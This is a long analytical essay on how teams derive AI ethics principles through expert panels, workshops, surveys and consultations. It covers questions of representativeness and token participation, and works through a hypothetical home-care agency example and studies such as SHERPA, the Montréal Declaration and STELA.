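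Panelists may have moved toward agreement because the comments contained good arguments or because they wanted to fit in. Developments in AI could also have changed their minds, since the first round began in May 2025 and the second ended in January 2026. To separate these explanations, a team could show half the panel only the comments and the other half only the percentages. If the percentages alone changed people's views as much as the comments did, the new agreement would be weak evidence for the strength of the arguments.

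### Wording that wins votes

Vague statements can win votes more easily because people with different aims can interpret them to suit their own. Seringa and colleagues' panel gave 92.6% support to balancing regulation so that it protects patients "without stifling innovation". A regulator and a software company could both agree to that and still disagree about specific rules.

The pattern is clear when similar recommendations from the same study stand side by side.

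| Passed | Support | Failed | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI transparent and accountable so that patients understand how their data is used | 96.3% | Tell people how their data was used to develop a model, including what was left out | 74.1% |
| Document AI development and share it openly with relevant stakeholders | 92.6% | Publish information about training databases and statistical methods | 77.8% |
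| Give patients a right to an explanation of AI recommendations | 88.9% | Let patients contest AI outputs they disagree with | 70.4% |

In each row, the statement that failed would give a hospital or developer something more definite or more burdensome to do. Some panellists may have had good reasons to reject these statements. For example, publishing details of a database could expose trade secrets. But a team that keeps only the left-hand column will produce a list that suggests more agreement than there was.

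Statements that fail expert review can also pass after rewording. In *Optimizing deprescribing of hospital-initiated opioids*, a study of how doctors should reduce opioid use that began in hospital, 13 panellists approved 43 of 49 items in the first round. The researchers revised the other six, and all six then passed an 80% threshold. Revision may have made those items clearer or just harder to object to, and readers need to see both versions to judge which.

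The answer options can also affect how much agreement a panel shows. In the chaplaincy study's first round, 75% of those who gave an opinion agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. In the second round, a separate version of the question also let panellists answer that the two are about equal or that it depends, and only 45.8% said the benefits are greater. Opinion may have hardly changed, because 38 people said the benefits are greater and 12 said the risks are, so 76% of those who chose one or the other chose the benefits.

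### Losing the divisive statements

Most Delphi teams remove statements that miss the threshold. In the study by Seringa and colleagues, two recommendations fell one vote short, with support from 21 of 27 panellists (77.8%). One was to publish information about training data and methods, and the other was to assess benefits separately from the viewpoints of patients, healthcare providers and administrators. Any six panellists could block a recommendation. Eight panellists worked for technology companies and two represented patients, but the survey was anonymous, so it is impossible to know who voted against what.

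Seringa and colleagues list all eight failures and discuss possible reasons for them. The final 55 recommendations do not include a right for patients to contest an AI system's output, although 19 of the 27 panellists wanted one.

Committees drop divisive proposals in a similar way. Some members of the EU's expert group wanted a central European research facility for AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. According to *We Need a CERN for AI*, the group could not agree, so it left the idea out of all its reports. A few months later, the Commission called for something similar in a policy paper, so the lack of consensus was a poor guide to whether anyone would pursue the idea.

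A panel's disagreements often show which questions someone will have to decide later. A team can preserve these questions by publishing a separate list of the statements that divided the panel, with the best reason for and against each.

### A panel as a test of reasons

Defenders of small panels can reply that this arithmetic is irrelevant because a panel's job is to find faults, not to estimate what experts in general think. When an engineer asks colleagues to check a bridge design, one who finds a fault is more useful than nine who approve. On this view, a panel of ten is large enough if its members know different things and take the job seriously.

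In Nichol and colleagues' study, several panellists worried about trials that diagnose young people who then can't get treatment. One panellist replied that treating this as an objection to screening could lead researchers to avoid screening people without insurance. The final recommendation is that researchers should assess whether patients can get follow-up care, but it doesn't tell them to avoid places where care is scarce. Another panellist pointed out that the eye-screening system had proved more accurate than human clinicians, which matters to anyone who fears that AI means second-rate care for poorer patients. The value of both contributions doesn't depend on how many people would have thought of them.

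This is the best case for expert review, but if the panel's job is to test reasons, a team can't also treat the percentages as evidence for a principle. Nor should it dismiss one person's strong objection because nine others disagreed. Seringa and colleagues suggest that organisations with few resources treat the eight recommendations with 100% support as non-negotiable minimums, including training staff in cybersecurity and investigating data breaches. But unanimity may show only that nobody objects to such measures. The right to contest an AI output may matter more to a patient and still divide a panel.

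Testing reasons also requires people who can find the faults in them. Seringa and colleagues invited outside ethicists and legal scholars, but none could take part. Some panellists did know bioethics, and the research team included a professor of health law. Whether or not ethicists have special moral authority, they are trained to notice when two people use "autonomy" in different senses. The people who rate the statements also need to be somewhat independent of those who write them, but three of the chaplaincy study's authors sat on its panel.

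Readers can't check a panel's judgment of a principle against later events, as they can with a forecast, so they have to rely on the experts' reasons. For the home-care agency, a useful report would record that one expert found "less care" ambiguous, that the agency changed it to "less or later care", and that another expert still objected because offering every client an interpreter would mean fewer visits for everyone.

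## How are the methods combined into one set of principles?

After the expert review, the home-care agency has interview transcripts, workshop notes, expert comments and published guidelines, and they don't all agree. Under many of the guidelines, the agency should collect as little personal data as possible. But workshop participants proposed that carers file health reports for clients who have no phone, so more people would handle more health data. The way the agency combines its methods affects who settles such conflicts.

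### In sequence, in parallel or in rounds

The simplest design is a sequence, in which each stage works on the output of the one before. For example, a literature review produces a list, interviewees comment on it, a workshop revises it and experts approve it. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) used a short version. It collected companies' motives for developing AI ethically from academic papers, standards, white papers, videos and blogs, then surveyed industry experts to validate the list. The last group in a sequence usually settles any conflict. If a care agency's experts come last and remove reporting by carers as a privacy risk, the clients who asked for it have no chance to object.

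In a parallel design, the team runs the methods separately and merges the results at the end. Interviewees never see the list from the literature, so a concern that appears in both the interviews and the literature has two fairly independent sources. Conflicts appear only during the merger, when the participants have left and the research team must resolve them alone.

A team can also work in rounds, repeatedly taking a draft back to participants and revising it. The agency could ask its clients whether they would let carers report on them. Some might accept reports about falls but not about their mood, and the agency could then require carers to get each client's consent. This would turn an apparent clash between privacy and equal care into a manageable question about requirements. Rounds take time, though, and participants drop out, as they do in Delphi studies. The organisers also still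 decide which comments to adopt, unless they have promised otherwise.

The design matters most for concerns that few people raise. If an interview picks up such a concern and each of three later stages has an 80% chance of keeping it, the concern has a 51% chance (0.8^3) of reaching the final list. If four methods instead run in parallel and each has a 40% chance of finding the concern, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.6^4) that at least one finds it. If the team keeps only what two or more methods found, the concern's chance of being kept is 52%. These figures are invented and assume that the stages and methods are independent. In this example, the two-method rule, though it seems cautious, discards the concern in about 40% of the cases where at least one method found it.

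### SHERPA: from 70 guidelines to seven requirements

SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data, worked in rounds. *Guidelines for the development and use of SIS* (Brey, Lundgren and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team found over 70 sets of guidelines and used eight criteria to cut them to 25. (SIS stands for "smart information systems", the project's name for AI combined with big data.) A document had to be in English, date from 2012 or later, focus on ethics, concern AI or big data, cover the field in general, give clear guidance and explain how to carry it out. It also had to be widely known or backed by important companies, organisations or governments.

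That last criterion favours bodies that already have influence. The 25 documents included the EU expert group's guidelines, the AI4People framework that informed them, and the Montréal Declaration.

Before drafting anything, the team sent a survey to 28 people due to attend a two-day workshop in Brussels in July 2019. Eighteen completed it: five from industry, four from universities, four from government and five from elsewhere, including healthcare and research ethics. According to the executive summary, stakeholders also commented on the text in three rounds, before and after the workshop discussions, and received the final version for approval. The revision history dates the first draft to 31 July, four weeks after the workshop, so either the earliest comments were on a preliminary text or they came later than the summary suggests.

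The survey most clearly affected the format of the guidelines. About 14 of the 18 respondents wanted something between a short, general list and a long, detailed one, and they suggested a brief summary followed by fuller explanations. The published guidelines use this format.

Other effects are harder to trace. Sixteen respondents wanted at least some tailoring to different industries, and the November 2019 draft added a section on special topics such as medical data and defence. The survey may have prompted the addition, but Annex 1, which covers stakeholder engagement, doesn't connect the two. It also doesn't list what changed after the later rounds of comment, and only one of the seven entries in the revision history mentions stakeholder feedback.

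None of this changed the highest-level principles much. Brey and colleagues write that their seven "high-level requirements", which are abstract enough to count as principles, mirror those of the EU expert group. They added liberty and dignity to human agency, moved human oversight to accountability, and put individual wellbeing alongside societal and environmental wellbeing. The reasons they give are coherence and ease of use, not stakeholder feedback. When the team compared the 25 documents, they sorted the contents under 25 headings, including consent, democracy and data minimisation, but they still used the expert group's seven headings to structure their requirements.

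This was a reasonable choice for a project that set out to make the expert group's values usable. Survey respondents had asked for close links to EU policy, and another competing list might not have helped anyone. SHERPA's main contribution is its requirements, which tie ethical demands to the steps developers already follow, from understanding the business problem to deploying the system.

### The Montréal Declaration: from seven values to ten principles

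The Montréal Declaration also started from a short list, but its organisers wrote their own. A committee of nine, mostly academics, drafted a preliminary version based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The Université de Montréal presented it in November 2017. Over 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders then took part in 15 deliberation workshops, according to the report of the Montréal Declaration (2018).

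In the main series, participants at 45 tables discussed stories set in 2025 about schools, courts and policing, workplaces, healthcare or cities. They wrote ethical issues on Post-it notes, chose two or three as priorities and proposed measures for the next two years. Other people answered an online questionnaire or sent in papers, so the methods ran partly in sequence and partly in parallel. Teams of experts then analysed the results and drafted the final text, which has ten principles.

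| Starting value or later proposal | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Well-being, autonomy, privacy, democracy, responsibility | Each kept a principle, some under a longer name |
| Justice | Split into equity and diversity inclusion |
| Knowledge | Lost its own heading; digital literacy, for example, went under autonomy |
| Caution | New principle of prudence |
| Environmental sustainability | New principle of sustainable development |
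| Explainability | Became rules under democratic participation |
| Solidarity | New principle, missing from the organisers' summary of proposals |

After the workshops, the organisers proposed splitting justice into two principles because participants had used the word for two kinds of concern. Some worried about algorithms that discriminate, others about who would get the benefits of AI. The organisers suggested a diversity principle to address discrimination and an equity principle to address the sharing of benefits. The headings in the final text match this proposal, but the rule against discrimination is now under equity, and diversity inclusion is mostly about protecting different opinions and ways of life.

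The principle of caution came from repeated doubts about whether AI systems were trustworthy and reliable. Under it, developers should anticipate misuse and test products before selling them.

Environmental sustainability was much less prominent at first, but it still became one of the ten principles. The organisers sorted the discussions into 12 categories of issue, and their account of the environmental category contains only one quotation, which begins "We don't often talk about the environmental aspect".

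Popularity didn't decide the other headings either. Knowledge was a priority at 21 of the 45 tables, the same number as justice and more than democracy, which had 16. Yet knowledge lost its heading, while democracy kept its heading and justice became two principles. The organisers acknowledge that the text is not simply "a straightforward record of what was said" in the workshops. They say that no formula exists for selecting principles, and that they adjusted their choice to take account of what participants expected and how the values fit together.

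The project was a consultation because the experts made the final decisions, though its effects were unusually visible. The organisers explain several of the changes, but not where the solidarity principle came from. It most likely came from what participants said under well-being, which resembles its rules about protecting human relationships.

Section 4.5 of the report gives a brief profile of the participants. It lists nearly as many men as women, but those figures add up to 227 people, fewer than half of the total. Most participants had a post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34. The organisers recruited through universities and partners' websites, but found that local efforts by public libraries worked best.

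The Montréal organisers mostly repeated their consultations with new groups, whereas SHERPA showed successive drafts to much the same people. New groups can raise new concerns. At the Maison d'Haïti, a community centre in Montréal, secondary-school students and retirees discussed a story about a smart refrigerator. They talked about cooking as a way to show affection, which nobody had mentioned in other consultations on the same story. People who see successive drafts can more easily notice when the organisers have misunderstood or ignored them. A project with enough money would consult new groups and also show successive drafts to the same people.

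### Two newer combinations

More recent teams have combined the same methods to produce something other than ethics principles. For *Co-Producing AI* (2025), Mushkani, Berard and colleagues drew on 76 written sources and four three-hour workshops held in Montréal in 2024. The 20 participants were nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil society advocates. Each workshop opened with a summary of the literature review's findings. The team coded the transcripts, combined the themes with the review and revised the result with participants. They produced a five-phase model of an AI system's lifecycle, from framing the problem to maintenance, in which citizens share in decisions throughout.

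The workshops added practical details that a literature review might miss. For example, one participant thought monthly meetings with community members could continue "only if the budget covers childcare and travel".

The review, the coding and the workshops all favor sharing decisions, but they are not independent of one another, so the support is weaker than the number of methods suggests. To pass the full-text stage of the review, a source had to address both co-production and design justice, an approach that gives authority to the people a design affects most. The researchers also took some of their initial codes from design-justice theory. Workshop participants may well be right that decisions should move closer to affected communities, but they argued this just after hearing a summary of this literature.

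Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026), in *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction*, started with a workshop. The researchers, who were working for the software company SAP, gave people who already knew AI agents 60 minutes to name what makes working with one a good experience. Five AI experts grouped the answers. The researchers then combined the groups with material from seven publications and dropped anything unrelated to user experience. This left eight principles for workplace agents, such as human control, reliability and ease of use.

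The team next ran a paper survey and 12 interviews to validate the framework. Human control was the most popular principle, with 65% of respondents placing it in their top three. But respondents were ranking a finished list, and the interview questions focused on each person's top three. This was a good way to find priorities, but it only weakly tested whether one of the eight should be removed or a ninth was missing, although the survey did leave room for comments. The team kept all eight principles, including collaborative partnership, which only 15% had put in their top three. Paimann and colleagues acknowledge that some principles overlap and that the first workshop was small and self-selected.

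The survey also shows why user-experience principles can't replace ethical ones. While 95% of respondents wanted a person to confirm an agent's critical business decisions, only 40% required that a human always remain accountable for what the agent does. Users may have understandable reasons for not wanting the blame, but people harmed by a bad decision still need someone to be accountable for it.

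### Does a ready list steer participants?

Anchoring is the tendency of a starting point to pull later answers towards it. A team that gives participants a list of principles may get comments on those principles and hear little about what the list leaves out.

The Montréal tables offer some evidence both ways. Eight citizens at a table on self-driving cars sorted most of their questions under the preliminary values. They also added security as a principle and made the risk of hacking one of their three priorities. In a session on the justice system, participants wanted a principle of "agency" because they feared that algorithms would ignore people's ability to change. Neither proposal got its own heading, but both have counterparts in the final rules, which require security testing and warn against locking people into a profile.

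Participants could go beyond the list, but five of its seven starting values still kept a principle of their own. The committee may have chosen well, or it may have chosen statements few people would object to, since it deliberately kept the preliminary version simple and easy to agree on. The organisers report no comparison with tables that worked without the list, so we can't tell how much of the stability came from anchoring.

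The organisers also anchored the analysis to the seven preliminary values by classifying the tables' priorities under them when counting. If a table's main concern was the environment, it would have been counted under another heading or not at all.

The organisers knew that a story can also influence which concerns people raise, so they wrote about a dispute over road lanes rather than the familiar puzzle of whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable accident. Besides hacking, the people at the table prioritised social exclusion and the loss of spontaneity in getting around. A story about a crash would probably have led to different priorities.

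A list of principles can also shape research years after its publication. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of ways to measure whether AI systems meet ethical principles, used the eleven principles from Jobin and colleagues' 2019 review as a fixed list. The researchers searched for those terms and accepted only studies that proposed a measure for at least one of the eleven principles. Three experts recommended 40 more papers, but under these rules a paper that only addressed a principle outside the list would not have qualified.

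The best precaution is to collect concerns before showing anyone a list, as Spiekermann and Winkler recommend. A large project could also test for anchoring by randomly choosing half its tables to get the list in the morning and giving it to the rest only after lunch. Starting without a list is worthwhile if the purpose is to find what existing lists lack, but starting with one makes more sense if the purpose is to work out what agreed principles mean in practice, as in SHERPA.

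### Tracing one concern through all four methods

A trace table links each final principle to the sources and remarks it came from and records every change made in between. The home-care agency's table on clients the ranking misses might look like this.

| Stage | Source or remark | Candidate principle afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Equity in the Montréal Declaration; fairness in the EU expert group's guidelines | The ranking should treat clients fairly | Starting point |
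| Interviews | A carer: "He's got no phone, so he sends no reports, so he's bottom of the list." | Clients without phones should not get less care | "Fairly" gave staff nothing to look for |
| Workshop | One client has dementia and always reports that she is fine; another speaks little English | Nobody should get less care because they cannot supply information in the form the system accepts | Missing phones are only one cause of the problem |
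| Expert review | "Less care" might not cover a visit that comes three days late | Nobody should get less or later care because they cannot supply information in the form the system accepts | Objection accepted: a late visit can do the same harm |
| Expert review | Offering every client an interpreter would mean fewer visits for everyone | No change | Objection rejected: the principle demands a workable way to report needs, and a relative or carer can often provide one |

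The principle no longer includes the word "phone", but the carer can see that her remark led to it and check that the final wording still covers the man she was talking about.

The last row is the most useful to an outsider because it gives a reason the objector can answer, whereas the word "rejected" alone would have ended the argument. The expert could reply that carers who file reports have less time for visits, so the problem remains. The agency would then have to estimate the lost time and say openly that it accepts the loss, or narrow the principle. It should also record who made each decision, especially if the managers who bought the system are ruling on objections to it.

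A trace table that covers only the final principles will miss concerns that disappeared along the way. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* describes a group that discussed Soline, an elderly woman with dementia who lives at home with a care robot. Her family can check everything the robot records. Participants asked whether Soline would want her family to know everything about her, but the example it gives of a proposal the group selected is about funding open-source algorithms. The concern about her privacy may have influenced the Declaration's privacy principle, or it may have gone no further than that discussion. Readers could check this if there were a second list with one line for each dropped or relocated concern.

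## Whose values do the resulting principles represent?

A trace table can show that a carer's remark led to a principle, but not whether other carers agree with her or whether she had any right to speak for the client without a phone. Project teams often respond to this doubt by calling their participants "representative", a word with several meanings that each support a different claim.

### Matching a population, covering viewpoints, speaking for a group

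Suppose the home-care agency has 400 clients, 12 of whom have no phone. If it questions 100 clients picked at random, it gets statistical representation, meaning the sample matches the population in known proportions. The agency can then estimate what share of its clients are happy to report their health by phone. But only about three of the 100 will have no phone, so the agency could find 97% satisfaction and learn almost nothing about the people the ranking fails.

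To represent perspectives, the agency includes each relevant viewpoint, whatever its share of the population. It might invite four clients without phones, a woman with dementia and a carer who works nights. It can then say that it has heard their objections and the reasons for them, but it can't say how many clients object, because it chose how many objectors to invite.

Neither method gives anyone authority to speak for a group, because only the group can grant it. A client whom a manager happened to invite can accept a principle only for herself. If the clients elect a council to negotiate with the agency, the council can accept a principle on their behalf, and they can vote its members out if they dislike the result.

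*Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide to involving stakeholders in AI projects by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, suggests that organisers can learn some of a group's views from proxies, such as relatives, carers, researchers and representative organisations. Proxies are useful. For example, a daughter can tell the agency what happens when a visit to her mother comes late, but that doesn't entitle her to agree on her mother's behalf that her mother's reports should count for less.

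### What the American public and AI practitioners chose

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people who build AI share the public's priorities. Qualtrics, a survey company, recruited 743 people matched to the US census by gender, age, race, region and household income. The researchers also surveyed 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data, and 175 AI practitioners. They dropped everyone who had failed more than one attention check, which left 516 people in the census-matched sample, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners.

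Those cuts removed 31% of the public sample and about 20% of each other sample. Qualtrics had matched the original 743 members of the public to the census, so if inattentive people differ from the rest in age or income, the remaining 516 match the census less well.

Respondents chose the five most important of 12 values. In the public sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers answered much like the public, though fewer chose accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

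The researchers took most of the 12 values from published guidelines and added performance. After pilot tests, they replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" and "beneficence" with "social good" because people had not understood the original terms. Respondents could not add other values, so the survey shows how the public ranks values that others chose.

In the next task, respondents rated how important seven of the values were in particular uses of AI. Practitioners rated most of these values, including fairness, lower than the public did. The two results are compatible because choosing five values out of 12 measures which values respondents put first, while a rating measures how much they care about each one. Fairness ranked higher among these practitioners' values than among the public's, but the practitioners did not care about it more than the public did.

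### Differences between uses, and the role of politics

The four uses were a clinic predicting disease, a bank predicting whether applicants will repay a loan, a marketing firm matching adverts to viewers and a streaming company recommending films. The table shows differences in average ratings, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1. The first three columns compare the other three uses with banking. The last compares practitioners with the public, after allowing for characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and political leaning.

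| Value | Medical | Marketing | Streaming | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.06 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Privacy | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Fairness | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Accountability | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Transparency | +0.03 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Performance | +0.04 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Autonomy | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.01 |

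Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Among the larger ones, the importance respondents gave to fairness fell about three times as much from a bank to a streaming service as from the public to practitioners. If a team asks how important fairness is "in AI", the answers will depend on which system each respondent has in mind.

Respondents also chose between conflicting values. Most put privacy above performance and fairness, and safety above autonomy and transparency. They were most divided over fairness and performance, favouring performance in the medical and streaming cases and fairness in banking and marketing.

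Political leaning predicted views on fairness better than experience of discrimination did. Liberal respondents were more likely to put fairness above performance, while people who reported discrimination were as undecided as everyone else on that choice, though they favoured fairness over privacy. Among practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, against 26% of the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this gap explains about 27% of the difference between the two groups' views on fairness. The smaller shares of women and black respondents among practitioners explain about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings overall. Hiring a workforce that resembles the public would therefore probably remove only part of the difference in views.

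The practitioner sample is the study's weak point. An open call on Twitter brought in 156 of the 175 practitioners, and mailing lists at one large technology company supplied the other 19. All 175 vouched for their own expertise. An open call from responsible AI researchers is likely to reach engineers already interested in the subject, who may care more about fairness than their colleagues do. The study supports a claim about what Americans in general rank highly, but its evidence about AI practitioners is much weaker.

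The study's results also suggest that a panel recruited by demographic quota can still miss some viewpoints, even with the right mix of ages and ethnic groups. The use of the system, the sample and all the personal characteristics together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings. Some of the rest is noise, but much of it must be disagreement between people with the same demographic characteristics.

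### Surveys in other countries

Later researchers have mostly changed the design instead of repeating it. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each person imagined using AI for medical care, a bank loan or education, and chose 11 times between two systems. Each system came with four of the eleven principles from Jobin and colleagues' review, such as privacy or solidarity. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each principle added to a system's appeal.

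People preferred systems that offered privacy most, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency, with sustainability and solidarity last. These preferences were mild. By the study's estimates, if two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, people would choose the one with privacy about 56% of the time.

Privacy was the strongest preference in Australia but the fifth strongest in China, where justice and fairness came first. This may be a real cultural difference, but the Chinese respondents came from a different online panel, and nearly all their preferences were weaker, which less consistent answering would also produce. None of the national samples is representative of its country. For example, only 17 of the 228 Germans were 50 or older. The study had no practitioner group, so it can't confirm or refute the gap that Jakesch and colleagues found.

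The largest group of respondents, 47%, showed almost no preference among the principles except a slight one for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call them "ethically disengaged" and suggest that they trust institutions to oversee AI, but some may just have found the systems hard to tell apart. The researchers also suggest that developers of health systems can give sustainability and solidarity a lower priority, since users do. That inference is doubtful, because both principles largely protect people other than the user, and the survey asked only what respondents would want for themselves.

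Averages can hide groups with different priorities in Europe too. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) describes a German survey about using AI to detect fraud. Overall, respondents considered seven principles equally important, but they fell into groups that prioritized them differently.

Research on practitioners is even more concentrated geographically. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies involving people who work on AI in companies. About 130 included participants from the United States, 62 from the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe, and nine from Asia.

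### STELA: from 44 people to 38 rules

In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind sought rules for chatbots that reflect the concerns of groups historically marginalised in the United States. They aimed to understand participants' perspectives rather than measure how common each view was. They recruited 12 women, 11 African Americans, nine Latino participants and 12 Southeast Asian participants, and paid each $150. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held two 90-minute online focus groups with each community.

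Experts on abusive speech first listed themes relevant to each group, and a language model generated conversations on those themes. The researchers selected ambiguous conversations and left out the most toxic and most harmless ones. In one, a chatbot tells a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that because of five years in industry, the engineer is "no longer considered underprivileged" and so can't get a scholarship. Participants rated how appropriate the replies were, discussed them with a moderator and rated them again. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it could not judge and pointed the user to someone who could.

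Two researchers then turned the comments into rules. When a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different groups and kept rules that only one researcher had spotted. Four outside experts checked the 38 resulting rules against what participants had said.

Bergman and colleagues compared these rules with three sets that developers wrote for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows how much of each set fell under six of their ten categories.

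| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial: does not take sides | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful: gives useful information and context | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble: does not make unfounded assumptions | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless: does not insult, threaten or endanger | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Honest: does not deceive or misrepresent itself | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
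| Respects human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The findings don't show that these communities care little about harm or rights. Participants discussed conversations from which the researchers had removed the most harmful content. All the conversations started from themes of offensive speech, so privacy or political freedom could only have come up by chance. The study also had no focus groups of, say, white men, so it can't show whether the wish for impartial and well-sourced answers is specific to marginalised groups or shared by chatbot users in general.

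The rules clearly linked to one community are better evidence of what the method adds. Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour. Developers could have thought of both rules, but anyone applying a general rule against harmful stereotypes would have to work them out.

The developers' rules in this comparison date from 2022 and 2023, several generations of models ago, so the table doesn't describe what guides current chatbots. Anthropic, for example, published an experiment with public input in October 2023, seven months after the focus groups ended.

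STELA's participants had no authority to speak for their communities, and the team doesn't claim they did. The participants also didn't write the rules or approve the final wording. Bergman and colleagues describe the process as neither fully participatory nor fully deliberative, since participants didn't have to reach agreement.

### Who hears about a workshop, and who can come

An organiser has to reach people before they can represent a group. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five researchers and studied how 37 AI projects recruited participants. Most projects recruited through organisations such as charities, and all five researchers relied heavily on personal networks. One of them preferred to approach strangers, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". But strangers often ignored them, and an unexpected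 offer of money could look like odd marketing research. The same researcher said that academics also have to deal with the consequences of what their university has previously done to a community.

People can also be missing for administrative reasons. Another interviewee left out a relevant group because getting approval to include it could have added years to the study. Many of the 37 projects did not fully document their recruitment, so readers often can't tell whether a group refused, never heard about the project, or was left out because including it was too difficult.

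In *When no one shows up (at first)*, Munarini (2025) frankly describes how one of three workshops on fairness in automated hiring nearly failed. Ten young people had registered, but only one was there at the start. Three more arrived within 40 minutes, two of them unregistered, so apparently only two of the ten came. The session for AI practitioners had drawn 14 people.

Munarini had no money to pay participants. Registration did not require an email address, so that people wary of surveillance would feel able to sign up, but this meant Munarini could not remind anyone to attend. The two better-attended workshops were part of larger events that already had an audience. Munarini suggests holding workshops at such events, and sending calendar files or using anonymous replies instead of emails.

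The four participants talked at length about their own experiences, and one helped run the next workshop. Munarini concludes that diversity matters more than numbers, which is reasonable if the aim is to collect perspectives. But four volunteers with a free evening and an interest in AI can't show what young jobseekers think in general. The people who most need work may be the least able to attend a two-hour unpaid workshop.

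Language can exclude people before a discussion begins. STELA required participants to speak fluent English, which suited its moderator but excluded some of the immigrants whom a chatbot might serve worst. Carroll and colleagues had their survey translated into Chinese and German and then back into English to catch changes in meaning. Familiar communication channels also help people take part. When Amsterdam consulted residents about bicycles that scan public spaces, some found WhatsApp and email easier to use than the city's existing channels, according to ECNL and SocietyInside.

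Timing affects who attends and how much influence they have. Evening or online sessions suit people with jobs or children. If organisers consult people before a design exists, participants can question whether to build the system at all, although they have less to react to. Once the system is ready for release, organisers can mostly offer them a choice of wording.

Some people who attend say little. ECNL and SocietyInside list "I will just look foolish" as a common worry among potential participants, and community representatives in the British policing workshop needed encouragement for a similar reason. Surveys have this problem too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites research in the European Union that treats unequal willingness to voice opinions about AI as a threat to their validity. A sample that matches the census can still underrepresent the views of people who tick "don't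 know".

These barriers tend to exclude the same people. In the Montréal consultations, for example, most participants were young and had studied beyond secondary school. An open invitation favours people with time, confidence and connections. To include others, a team has to budget for payment, interpreters, childcare and several visits before the first workshop.

### The charge of token participation

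Even a well-recruited group may have no effect on the result. This worry underlies the term "participation-washing", which *The Right to AI* (2025) applies both to participants' lack of power and to a lack of follow-through. Critics add that organisers can then cite the consultation to justify a decision they had already made.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* cites a review by Corbett and colleagues, who found many participatory AI projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Aaronson and Moreno examined three government consultations and also found few signs that these had any influence.

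Evidence that participants had little influence is much easier to find than evidence that organisers acted in bad faith. A draft may stay the same after a consultation because the organisers ignored the participants, or because the participants thought it was good. Participation can also have no lasting effect even when everyone means well. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said their partner organisations were no longer using the systems they had built together, in some cases because the researchers had moved to other universities.

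These cases may feel much the same to participants. They gave their time and nothing changed, but the project team can still report having consulted them.

### Publishing influence and allowing refusal

One reply to the charge is to publish what participants changed. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger", a standard record of who took part and what influence they had, which would work across suppliers and over time. ECNL and SocietyInside recommend public change logs, and advise organisers to say before they start which decisions are no longer open. A client who learns that the agency has already bought the ranking system can then decide whether to spend time discussing its principles.

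ECNL reports that its pilot with the social media platform Discord went well, and that early involvement let it influence several products. However, ECNL was a partner in the project, so it was judging its own work.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) objects that ledgers and logs still let the institution decide what counts as participation. As its measurements become more refined, the institution can more efficiently filter out contributions that don't fit its categories. The home-care agency's trace table has this weakness. It has a place for a client who wants "less care" changed to "less or later care", but none for one who says that no computer should decide when she gets out of bed. The agency could add a row for objections to the whole system and fill it by asking a question from Munarini's workshops, whether AI is necessary here at all, but it would still decide what to do with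 the answers.

Some writers want participants to have the power to refuse. ECNL and SocietyInside count the ability to refuse or dispute as part of meaningful engagement, and *The urban right to AI* argues for enforceable standing that begins when a city commissions or buys a system.

The interviews in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* show that people who have a right to refuse to contribute to AI may have to give up something they value to use it. A volunteer moderator of an online community knew that AI companies were training models on its data, but her only way to refuse was to leave a community that meant a lot to her. By contrast, a clinician who labelled mental health data for a company could turn down sessions she found too distressing and keep her job.

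In the simplest form of refusal, the home-care agency's clients could withhold their names from the final list and publish their reasons beside it. The agency could still adopt the principles but could no longer present those clients as supporters. This would take very little effort and would answer much of the charge that the agency is claiming approval they haven't given.

A veto would shift more power to clients, but two clients chosen by a manager have no more right to block a principle for the other 398 than to accept one for them. If the agency wants its clients to be able to stop a principle, it needs a council that they elected.

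## Can mass consultation, citizen panels or simulated participants widen the process?

The home-care agency can let its clients elect a council because it knows who they are, but a company whose chatbot answers people all over the world has no list of everyone it affects. Developers and researchers have tried to reach beyond the usual workshop participants by consulting a thousand or more people online, choosing a panel by lottery, and using AI models to simulate the people who are missing.

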